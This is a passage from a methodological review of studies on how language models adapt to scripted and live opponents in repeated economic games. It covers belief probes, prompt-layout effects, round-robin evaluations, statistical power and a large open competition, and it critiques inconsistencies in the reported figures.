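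### A change of strategy in mid-match

Changing the opponent's strategy during a match should be a more direct test of adaptation, because a habit that suited the old strategy may not suit the new one. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, did this in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but their account of the result contradicts itself.

The paper's introduction states that models adapted more slowly than people and gives a figure of 24.5 rounds, but its results table shows the opposite. The best model took 3.7 rounds to recover after a switch, and people took 5.4. The 24.5 figure matches neither measurement, and in a 50-round match with a switch halfway through, it would be almost all the remaining rounds. The abstract agrees with the table, so the table's direction is more likely the intended one.

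Singh and colleagues also state that people cooperated more than the model after the switch, but the table lists cooperation rates of 62.3 per cent for people and 66.8 per cent for the model. The model's average payoff of 4.01 is too high for that rate. At payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who cooperates in 66.8 per cent of rounds can average at most 3.66, so the two figures must cover different rounds or at least one is wrong.

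The measure of recovery is also a problem, because the experiment appears to treat a return to the earlier level of cooperation as successful adaptation. If a cooperative opponent turns into an unconditional defector, the best response is to stop cooperating for good, and a model that did so would never "recover". A better measure would be the number of rounds until a player consistently makes the best response to the new strategy. Given this problem and a sample of only ten human participants, the experiment cannot settle whether models or people adapt faster.

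### Hidden opponent types

A model may have the information it needs about an opponent and still choose badly. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested for this in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, all open models. In their simplest setting, the model plays a repeated game with two actions, A and B, against an opponent that picks A with a fixed but hidden probability. The model is given the payoffs, which vary from game to game, and the full history.

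The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple statistical tool, to estimate the opponent's probability from the model's internal activity just before it chose. They also asked the model for its own estimate. The probe's estimates, which they call internal beliefs, were more accurate than the model's stated ones. Choosing the best response to the probe's estimate would have raised the model's expected payoff in about 95 per cent of games.

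That percentage overstates the failure because it counts gains of any size, and a model that assigns even a small probability to the worse action could still increase its payoff. Llama achieved 34 per cent of the possible improvement over random play, which is a more informative figure. Best responses to the models' stated beliefs would also have raised payoffs, so the conclusion does not depend entirely on the probe.

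It is less clear that the models had inferred much. When an opponent picks A with a fixed probability, a good estimate of that probability is close to the share of earlier rounds in which it picked A. Sobotka and colleagues found that a probe trained on the information in the prompt did nearly as well at estimating this probability as one trained on the model's internal activity. Failing to use a simple count is still a failure, but it is different from recognising a complex strategy and ignoring it.

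In harder versions, the models had to work out which of two types the opponent was. When each type had one stated strategy, the type could be identified from the larger models' internal activity more than 75 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell below 65 per cent when each type had different strategies for two kinds of round, and it was sometimes close to chance when the model had to derive the strategies from payoffs. Yet the larger models chose the best response most often in that last version. How well a model chooses therefore does not show whether it has identified its opponent.

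The models also became less responsive to new evidence as a match went on. By round 10 of the repeated games, the agreement between the changes in their internal beliefs and the changes that probability theory requires had fallen by more than half. A study with very short matches could miss this decline.

### Beliefs during written reasoning

Some models write out their reasoning before they choose, which lets researchers follow an estimate of the opponent as it develops. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* tracks this estimate sentence by sentence for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 in 250 Prisoner's Dilemma games, 50 against each of five scripted opponents. Random guessing would identify the right opponent 20 per cent of the time.

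| Opponent | Correct identification, before and after reasoning | Probability of the best action, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 2% → 88% | 27% → 83% |
| Always Defect | 91% → 96% | 34% → 94% |
| Random | 0% → 26% | 32% → 87% |
| Grim | 10% → 21% | 41% → 88% |
| Tit for Tat | 49% → 51% | 71% → 35% |

Reasoning improved the model's choices against four of the five opponents, but mostly by making defection more likely. Defection is the best response to Always Cooperate, Always Defect and Random, and also to Grim once the model has defected. Against Tit for Tat, where cooperation is best, the probability of defection rose from 29 to 65 per cent. The average probability of the best action against the other four opponents rose from 34 to 88 per cent, so an evaluation without Tit for Tat would show only the improvement, while one that used Tit for Tat alone would suggest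 that reasoning makes choices worse.

The results for Random also show that a model can choose well without identifying its opponent. After reasoning, the model recognised Random about a quarter of the time, but it usually defected, which is a safe choice against an opponent that does not react. However, it defected less against Tit for Tat than against the three non-reactive opponents, and it tended to cooperate in rounds where it had correctly identified Tit for Tat.

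In 94.6 per cent of the Tit for Tat rounds where the model misidentified its opponent, it had favoured the right answer earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned it. Some of these errors were hard to avoid because the prompt showed only the last ten rounds. If the model kept defecting, Tit for Tat would defect in response, and ten rounds of mutual defection would look the same as a record against Always Defect.

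### What changes when a model knows about its opponent

If a model fails because it has not identified its opponent, telling it the opponent's rule should help. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* reports a test of this with GPT-4, which never cooperated again with an opponent that defected once and then always cooperated. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance what the opponent would do, it defected in all ten rounds.

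GPT-4's refusal to forgive was the highest-scoring response to this opponent. At the study's payoffs, permanent defection earns 95 points against it, while permanent cooperation earns 72. The refusal therefore does not necessarily mean that GPT-4 failed to see that the opponent had become cooperative. But defection is the best response to any opponent that ignores the model's moves, so the test cannot show how well GPT-4 tailors its play to a description. A more informative test would tell GPT-4 that the opponent plays Tit for Tat, in a match with no known end.

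Less specific information had the opposite effect. When told that players sometimes make mistakes, GPT-4 began to cooperate again after the defection. The same model could therefore appear forgiving or unforgiving against the same scripted opponent, depending on one sentence in the prompt.

The same study has a clearer case of a model failing to use what it can predict. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. A player earns 10 points for a match on its preferred option, 7 for a match on the other option, and nothing for a mismatch. GPT-4 kept choosing its preferred option against an opponent that alternated between the two, so they matched only half the time. Over ten rounds that earns 50 points, while following the alternation would earn 85. GPT-4 could predict the other player's moves, and asking it for a prediction before each choice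 improved its coordination.

*FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) introduces software that can tell each agent how likely its opponent is to have a certain personality. The first published tests of the software gave each agent a cooperative or selfish personality but did not tell it its opponent's. Any differences between those conditions therefore come from the agents' own instructions and the resulting play, and are not evidence that models respond to a description of an opponent.

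A description of the opponent can also affect a model's behaviour through what it implies about the opponent's choice. Models can seem to favour copies of themselves. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel, ICML 2026) studied more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models and separated the opponent's identity from whether its choices were likely to match the model's own. Models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs as with a correlated copy.

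The payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma may explain why. A model that expects its opponent to make the same choice as itself is in effect choosing between 3 points each for cooperating and 1 point each for defecting, so cooperation looks better. The finding means that an evaluator who tells a model it is playing a copy of itself may be measuring its response to expected similarity rather than loyalty to its own kind. Two studies with identical opponents can therefore get different results if only one describes the opponents to the models.

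### Missing inference, unused inference or the prompt

The best explanation depends on the opponent. Against the recursive learners, the evidence points to a failure of inference. GPT-5.4 could do the calculation when it had the rules and choose well when it had the opponent's belief, but it could not reliably infer that belief from the history. Against opponents with a fixed probability, a simple count was enough, but the open models in the study by Sobotka and colleagues still achieved only part of the available gain, which suggests that they did not fully use the information they had.

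These studies also used different models, which may matter as much as the opponents. Sobotka and colleagues found that the gap between beliefs and actions largely closed for GPT-5.4 mini in games with two actions but reopened in games with three. Stronger models may therefore have less trouble acting on a simple inference, and their main difficulty against complex opponents would be making the inference itself. When the researchers wrote the open models' internal beliefs into the prompt, the models changed their actions but did not consistently earn more. In hide-and-seek, by contrast, correct beliefs clearly improved GPT-5.4's choices. However, those beliefs were exact while the open models' were estimates, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the model.

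Some failures are due to the prompt alone. The open models favoured the action labelled A, regardless of the order of the options. They often gave A a probability above 90 per cent when it was the best response to their internal belief, but gave B a much lower probability when B was best. If an opponent's strategy makes A the better action, such a model looks as though it has adapted.

Wording can change behaviour even when the game stays the same. Zheng and colleagues described a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma either as having one round or as having no chance of continuing. The six models cooperated 16 per cent of the time with the first description and 33 per cent with the second, while people cooperated about 10 and 9 per cent of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperation rate rose from 37.5 to 100 per cent.

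The required answer format can raise one model's score and lower another's. Xie and colleagues asked some models to name the opponent's strategy, predict its next action and state the best response before choosing. This raised GPT-5.4's score as hider against the level-2 learner by 9.0 points a match, but its gain of 1.7 as seeker could be chance. Against win-stay, lose-shift, Qwen2.5-32B's score fell by 26.8 points as seeker and 31.9 as hider, although that comparison used older runs with somewhat different prompts. Simple alternation beats that opponent, so the longer format may have disrupted a pattern of play that was already working.

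A model also has to turn its prediction into the right choice for its role. In one set of 1,000 decisions as seeker, an untrained Qwen2.5-7B named the best response to its own prediction only 394 times, compared with 959 times as hider. It seems to have often avoided the predicted place even when its task was to find the opponent there, which an evaluator would have missed by testing it only as hider.

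Researchers could compare the explanations directly by giving one model the same game histories with no information about the opponent, with the opponent's rule, and with the correct probability of the opponent's next move. Swapping the action labels and the model's role in each version would expose errors caused by the prompt. Researchers would also need to include opponents that simple habits cannot beat and repeat the comparison in live play, where the model's choices also determine what it can learn.

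## How results change when language models face one another

When two language models play each other, a small change in one player alters the history that both see. The opponent responds to the changed moves, the first player responds in turn, and the effect can grow or disappear over the match. Among the simplest scripted opponents, Tit for Tat can produce this feedback, but Always Cooperate, Always Defect and Random cannot.

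The formulas for last-move strategies can separate this feedback from the direct effect of a change. Suppose an agent has p = 0.98 and q = 0.1, and rewording its prompt lowers p to 0.88. The table gives the agent's long-run cooperation rate in four kinds of match.

| Match | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| Original agent with a copy of itself | 83.3% |
| Reworded agent against a recording of the original agent's moves | 75.0% |
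| Reworded agent with the original agent, live | 56.8% |
| Reworded agent with a copy of itself | 45.5% |

The recorded moves cannot change, so the fall from 83.3 to 75.0 per cent is the direct effect of the new prompt. A live opponent also starts to cooperate less, which lowers the rate by another 18.2 points. Giving the opponent the new prompt as well lowers it by a further 11.3. An evaluator who compares the two prompts only in self-play sees a fall of 37.9 points and cannot separate these effects. In ten-round matches that open with cooperation, the fall is smaller, from 93 to 68 per cent.

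### One persona in three layouts

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* tested the same prompt change against scripted opponents and in live play. Each model was told to maximise its long-term payoff, look for patterns to exploit in its opponent and stay competitive. This persona was written as ordinary sentences, a bulleted list or a small table. Every condition had 30 matches of ten rounds.

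In the live matches, two copies of a model played each other with the same layout. In the scripted matches, a model played Tit for Tat, Random, Always Cooperate and Always Defect. The researchers measured the absolute change in cooperation with each opponent under a new layout and averaged the four. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Sentences to list, scripted | Sentences to list, live | Sentences to table, scripted | Sentences to table, live |
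|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2 per cent of rounds when the persona was written in sentences and in 23.0 per cent when it was written as a list. Layout seems to have mattered more than wording, because GPT-5.2's live cooperation was 74 percentage points higher with the table than with the list, although the two use almost the same words.

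The paper emphasises the change from sentences to a list, which had a larger effect in live play than against scripted opponents for every model except DeepSeek V3.2. But for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the change from sentences to a table had a large effect against scripted opponents and a much smaller one in live play.

The researchers also varied how they described the game and how they presented the record of earlier rounds, which makes 48 comparisons across the four models. Live play enlarged the effect of changing the prompt in 9 comparisons, reduced it in 15, and made no detectable difference in 24. These counts are approximate evidence, since the comparisons overlap and the researchers did not adjust the intervals for the number of comparisons. They are still enough to reject the idea that live play generally magnifies the effect of changing the prompt.

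A simple fixed rule can produce either pattern. When p falls from 0.98 to 0.88 in the earlier example, long-run cooperation changes by 10 points against Always Cooperate, 5 against Random, 38 against Tit for Tat and not at all against Always Defect. The average is 13 points, compared with 38 in self-play. The researchers' measure would count this as amplification, although the agent treats live and scripted opponents the same way. Three of the four scripted opponents don't respond to the agent's moves, so averaging across all four dilutes the feedback from Tit for Tat. Comparing live play with play against Tit for Tat alone would better test what a live opponent adds.

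Suppose an agent cooperates first and always answers cooperation with cooperation, and a new prompt raises its forgiveness rate from 0 to 0.3. Two copies of this agent never defect, so the change has no effect in self-play. Against the four scripted opponents, the effect averages 11 points, because Always Defect and Random defect against the agent. Self-play can therefore miss a change in behaviour because it covers too few histories of play.

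Neither example explains GPT-5.2's results with the table layout. Two copies of the model cooperated in about 97 per cent of rounds with the table and 98 per cent with sentences, so they saw little except mutual cooperation. If the model followed the same rule against Always Cooperate and Tit for Tat, it would probably see much the same history, and the layout should make little difference. Even with a change of 100 points against both Random and Always Defect, the average change across the four opponents would be only about 50, below the reported 58.9.

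The ranking of the layouts by cooperation rate also changed. Against scripted opponents, cooperation changed by 27.1 points between the sentence and list layouts, 31.8 between list and table, and 58.9 between sentences and table. Because the first two differences add up to the third, the list's cooperation rate must have been between the other two against each of the four opponents, apart from rounding. In live play, the list's rate was about 75 points below both.

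GPT-5.2 therefore seems to have followed different rules in the two arrangements, perhaps because the prompts differed. In the memory-format tests, for example, the record used "the opponent" for the other player in scripted matches and "the other agent" in live ones. The persona results may partly reflect such differences in the prompts rather than the feedback between two players.

Another result raises the same doubt. With the persona written in sentences, GPT-5.2's live cooperation rose by 19.3 points when the researchers described the moves as cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person. Its cooperation under the standard description was therefore at most 80.7 per cent, but the persona test recorded 98.2 per cent under what look like the same settings. Either another setting differed or 30 matches were too few to measure the rate precisely.

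The researchers could isolate the feedback by using identical prompts in both arrangements and adding live matches in which only one player receives the new layout. Comparing these with live matches in which both players receive it would show how much of the 75.2 points came from the opponent's altered instructions.

### Every model against every other

In self-play, each model plays against itself, so no two models face the same opponent. A round robin, in which every model plays every other, gives them more similar sets of opponents. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested every possible match-up among six language models in four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a trust game, a three-player public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, in which each player names a price and gains by slightly undercutting the other.

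All six models always defected when they played these games only once. Any pool made from these models would therefore have a cooperation rate of zero, and we could not use that rate to learn how they treat different opponents. Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that give selfish players a reason to cooperate, including repeating the game with the same co-player. After each round, there was a fixed probability of another, so the models did not know which round would be the last.

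The researchers summarised the results with three measures, each of which makes a different assumption about the population:

- **Average payoff** treats every match-up as equally important. It suits a user who expects to meet the six models about equally often.
- **Payoff after replicator dynamics** assumes that models with above-average payoffs become more common. A model that earns its points from weak opponents loses that advantage as those opponents disappear.
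- **Deviation ratings** take their weights from an equilibrium of the game, so they do not estimate how often anyone will meet each model.

These measures can rank the same agents differently. For example, Tit for Tat and Always Defect earn the same average payoff in long matches against an equal mix of themselves and Always Cooperate, but Always Defect dies out under the replicator equation.

Tewolde and colleagues conclude that the Gemini 3 models did best overall, judged by payoffs. This does not mean that those models cooperated most. The payoffs in individual match-ups would be more useful to someone who expects to meet one of the six models far more often than the others.

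They also found that evolutionary pressure increased cooperation once the games included the added arrangements. This calculation changes only how common each model is, so the models themselves do not learn to cooperate. It assumes that a model's behaviour towards each opponent stays the same as the population shifts, which is reasonable for a fixed model with a fixed prompt, but less so if developers revise their agents after losing.

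### When the co-player changes every round

Tewolde and colleagues report that repetition produced cooperation, but that this cooperation fell drastically when co-players varied. In the reputation version of their games, a player meets a new co-player each round and can see the co-player's earlier interactions. A player who defects must therefore rely on later co-players to overlook it, and punishing a defector may make a player look like a defector to the next co-player.

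The way players are matched can change how often they cooperate, even when the rule and the population stay the same. Suppose 90 per cent of a large population plays Tit for Tat and 10 per cent always defects. With fixed partners, the Tit for Tat players cooperate in 91 per cent of their moves over ten rounds. If everyone instead gets a random new partner each round, and the Tit for Tat players copy that partner's last move against somebody else, they cooperate in 65 per cent of their moves over ten rounds and in only 39 per cent in the tenth.

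Cooperation declines because each punishment leads to another. A player that defects against an unconditional defector has a defection on its record, so its next partner defects against it, and so on. A record that also showed whom each player had faced would help partners distinguish punishment from exploitation. Tewolde and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether records should include this.

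The capable models cooperated more under two other arrangements. In one, players could sign contracts that transfer points between them depending on their actions. In the other, they could delegate their move to a mediator that takes into account who else has delegated. Both let a player make its cooperation depend on the other player's without inferring a strategy from earlier rounds.

An evaluator should therefore report how players were matched as well as who they were. Two evaluations could use the same six models, weighted equally, and still find very different levels of cooperation if only one kept the pairs together.

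### How many matches and how many opponents

A model's payoff can depend on its opponents even when it has no chance to react to them. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) ran single-round matches between ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each pair played each of five games 300 times. These matches can show how payoffs vary with the opponent, but they cannot measure reactivity because the models have no earlier rounds to respond to.

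They also built selectors, programs that choose which of the ten models to use in each round against an unknown opponent. The selectors later joined the models in a larger pool. The models were still given only the current round, so they could not adapt to the selectors, yet some of their scores changed considerably. The table shows four of these scores on a scale from 0 to 100. In Chicken, the worst result comes when neither player gives way. In the Cournot duopoly, two firms each choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises.

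| Game | Model | Pool of models | Models and selectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | Granite 4.1 3B | 87.5 | 86.7 |
| Chicken | Granite 4.1 8B | 69.6 | 78.2 |
| Cournot duopoly | Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 35.2 | 35.0 |
| Cournot duopoly | Qwen3.5 9B | 23.2 | 39.0 |

The smaller Granite model always gave way in Chicken, while the 8-billion-parameter version refused to in 96 per cent of rounds. An agent that refuses does well against opponents that give way and badly against others that refuse. The gap between the two models more than halved in the larger pool. In the Cournot duopoly, the order of Mistral Small and Qwen3.5 9B reversed.

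One possible reason is that the selectors took each model's cost into account, so they may have favoured the cheaper ones. If so, adding selectors had much the same effect as adding copies of those models. Mammadli and colleagues warn against comparing scores across their tables because each score depends on the pool it came from. The changes in the table above illustrate this. The same caution applies to the 16 models that played each other in Affonso's study.

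The researchers also calculated the smallest difference between two models that an evaluation could reliably detect. For a standard test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, the formula is

δ = 2.80 × √((ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / M)

Here K is the number of matches against each opponent, and M is the number of opponents that both models faced. The terms σ_A and σ_B measure how much each model's score varies between matches with the same opponent. The term ω measures how much the gap between the two models varies from one opponent to another. In a round robin of ten models without self-play, M is 8, because the two models being compared both face the other eight.

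Playing more matches against each opponent reduces the error from scores varying between matches (σ_A and σ_B), but not the error from the gap between the models varying between opponents (ω). Suppose there are 8 shared opponents, σ_A and σ_B are both 40 points, and ω is 10 points. The smallest detectable difference is then 16.0 points with 20 matches per opponent, 10.9 with 150 and 10.4 with 300. No number of matches can reduce it below 9.9 points. To halve that limit, the evaluator would need 32 shared opponents.

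Extra matches eventually stop helping. Mammadli and colleagues state in the main text that the share of detectable differences stabilises at around 150 matches in every game. However, their appendix reports that some games produced no detectable differences even with all 300 matches, so playing 150 matches does not guarantee a reliable ranking.

The number of matches needed per pairing depended heavily on the game. In the Cournot duopoly, 20 were enough to reproduce 95 per cent of the pairwise orderings found with 300. Colonel Blotto, in which players divide a budget between battlefields, needed 200 because nearly all the models spread their budgets evenly, which left little difference between them to detect.

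The formula with ω is appropriate if the eight opponents are a sample from a larger population, because the differences between them add uncertainty. If they are the only opponents that matter, the evaluator can leave ω out, and more matches will keep improving the estimate. A ranking can therefore be precise for the tested pool but a poor guide to results against other pools.

### Opponents that change during the test

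When selectors play each other, the opponent may use a different model in every round. The best selector in Mammadli and colleagues' experiments used Thompson sampling. This selector estimates how well each model has done, draws a random value for each based on that estimate and its uncertainty, and uses the model with the highest value. In the Cournot duopoly, its average payoff was 39.4 against fixed models and 47.1 against other selectors.

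A selector that used all its past results scored higher than two versions that discarded or discounted old ones, even though forgetting might be expected to help against changing opponents. On a measure that combines payoff and cost, it scored 72.4, compared with 65.9 for the version that used only the last 50 results and 63.1 for the one that gradually discounted older results.

This is weak evidence against forgetting in general. Each pairing was run only once, for 300 rounds, and what a selector learned early influenced its later choices, so the rounds were not independent. The reported margins of error, all below one point, therefore probably understate the uncertainty. Repeating the runs from the start would show how often the same version wins.

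In larger populations, changing the prompt can affect whom agents interact with as well as what they do. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* includes a simulated social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation. Over 15 rounds, they could post, repost, reply or do nothing. The researchers described each agent in either a list or prose, with the same information in both.

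With GPT-5.2, the agents chose the same type of action under both descriptions 99.7 per cent of the time, but the same person to interact with only 55.1 per cent of the time. The prose description increased interactions between people with different opinions by about 5 percentage points, which an evaluator who counted only posts and replies would have missed. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the prose description reduced such interactions by about 7 points.

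The 55.1 per cent figure is hard to interpret without a baseline from two runs that use the same description, because language models can choose different people by chance and those choices affect what everyone sees next. The changes in interactions between groups are better evidence because they are averaged over 30 pairs of runs. But the experiment was not a repeated game with payoffs, so the result is about how prompt effects spread through a population, not about cooperation or reciprocity.

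### A very large record of play against unknown opponents

The largest set of live matches comes from a public competition. For *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) entered five agents on a platform called GLEE and recorded 298,357 games between 3 and 17 August 2026. The games were split almost equally among bargaining over a shared sum, negotiating the price of an item, and persuading a buyer whose purchases depend on claims about quality.

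The five focal agents faced a mixture of opponents. The GLEE Competition (2026) invited people in its call for entries to run agents live against other agents and human players, or to play the games themselves. Its leaderboard also included language models that the organisers ran as benchmarks. The focal agents themselves combined fixed economic rules with limited use of Claude Sonnet 5, and the rules took over whenever the model's answer was late, invalid or unavailable.

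Zhang and colleagues do not explain how the platform matched players, so we cannot assume that matching was random. Non-random matching could affect any average taken from the record. If the platform paired agents with similar ratings, an agent that improved would meet stronger opponents and its results might hardly change. If it paired whoever was available, the mix of opponents could vary with the time of day. A very large number of games does not remove either problem.

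The researchers labelled opponents by their behaviour, classing 44.6 per cent as competitive and hardline in negotiation, compared with 11.0 per cent in bargaining. But the labels depended on what happened during the game, including how an opponent's offers changed, so an opponent could have become hardline in response to the focal agent. The labels therefore describe interactions and cannot be treated as types fixed before the match.

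Zhang and colleagues classed the focal agents' behaviour as assertive in 82.4 per cent of negotiations. That figure may partly reflect the labelling system, because assertive was also the default label when no other rule applied.

They then tested whether an agent did better with a structured summary of the game so far, including signs of the opponent's behaviour. They alternated the agent with and without the summary between parallel streams of games. A game counted only if the opponent was automated and had already shown the relevant type of behaviour. The table shows the difference in scores, measured as percentiles among results for the same role and game settings.

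| Game | Games played | Games that counted | Gain from the summary | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 334 | 38 | +2.5 | −13.1 to +18.6 |
| Negotiation | 334 | 100 | +1.9 | −8.4 to +12.2 |
| Persuasion | 332 | 80 | −1.5 | −13.0 to +10.2 |

None of these results establishes a benefit or a harm. In a later persuasion experiment, the summary could change the agent's actual messages and purchases. The estimated gain rose to 7.3 points, but the interval still included zero (−0.4 to 15.0), and the researchers stopped the experiment after 866 of 1,000 planned games.

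The 298,357 games do not make these comparisons more precise because the earlier games were not part of the experiment. Narrowing the bargaining interval to about 2.5 points either side would take about 13,000 games, if the same share of them counted. The researchers had already recorded 98,833 bargaining games in 15 days, so they could have collected enough for a clear answer.

Because the platform could not replay an opponent, Zhang and colleagues also built a simulator that gave both versions identical conditions. In persuasion, the summary changed the chosen strategy in 63.9 per cent of cases but left the average score almost the same, at 33.99 compared with 34.00. This comparison is much more precise than the live one, but the simulated opponents followed equations that the researchers had written, so the summary's value against real entrants may differ.

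### Control, realism and repeatability

The live opponent pools in these studies differ so much from each other that they need separate treatment, although researchers often describe the choice as simply between scripted opponents, which are easy to control, and live ones, which are more realistic.

| Opponent pool | Control | Realism | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted strategies | The experimenter knows the exact rule | Few real opponents follow such simple rules | Anyone can recreate the opponents exactly |
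| Open models, as in Mammadli and colleagues | The model and prompt are known, but not the rule | Resembles settings where those models meet | Others can run the same models, though individual moves vary by chance |
| Copies of a company's hosted model | The prompt is known, but changing it for both players combines several effects | Suits settings where copies meet | Possible only while the company offers the same version |
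| Open competition, as in GLEE | The experimenter controls only the focal agents | Includes people and independently built agents | Nobody can replay a match with the same opponent |

Live opponents can be unrealistic too. GLEE's entrants were competing for prizes worth $6,000 in total, which may have made them behave differently from ordinary buyers and sellers. Two copies of GPT-5.2 with the same instructions are a realistic pair only if one company runs both sides of a transaction. If the other side belongs to someone else, a mixed pool of models would be more relevant.

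Scripted opponents remain the better choice for finding out what rule an agent follows. After a change of prompt, constant cooperators and constant defectors can show whether the agent has changed p, its probability of cooperating after the opponent cooperates, or q, its probability of cooperating after the opponent defects. Matches between models can then show whether the players' reactions to each other amplify that change or keep them out of the situations where it would affect their play.

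A researcher can connect the two by saving an opponent's moves from a live match and playing them back to the focal agent under the old and new prompts. Both versions then face identical moves, including the irregular ones that simple scripts leave out. The recording cannot respond if the agent behaves differently, so playing the same opponent live would show how the opponent's reactions affect the results. Researchers can repeat live matches with open models they run themselves, but GLEE's opponents were no longer available after a match ended.
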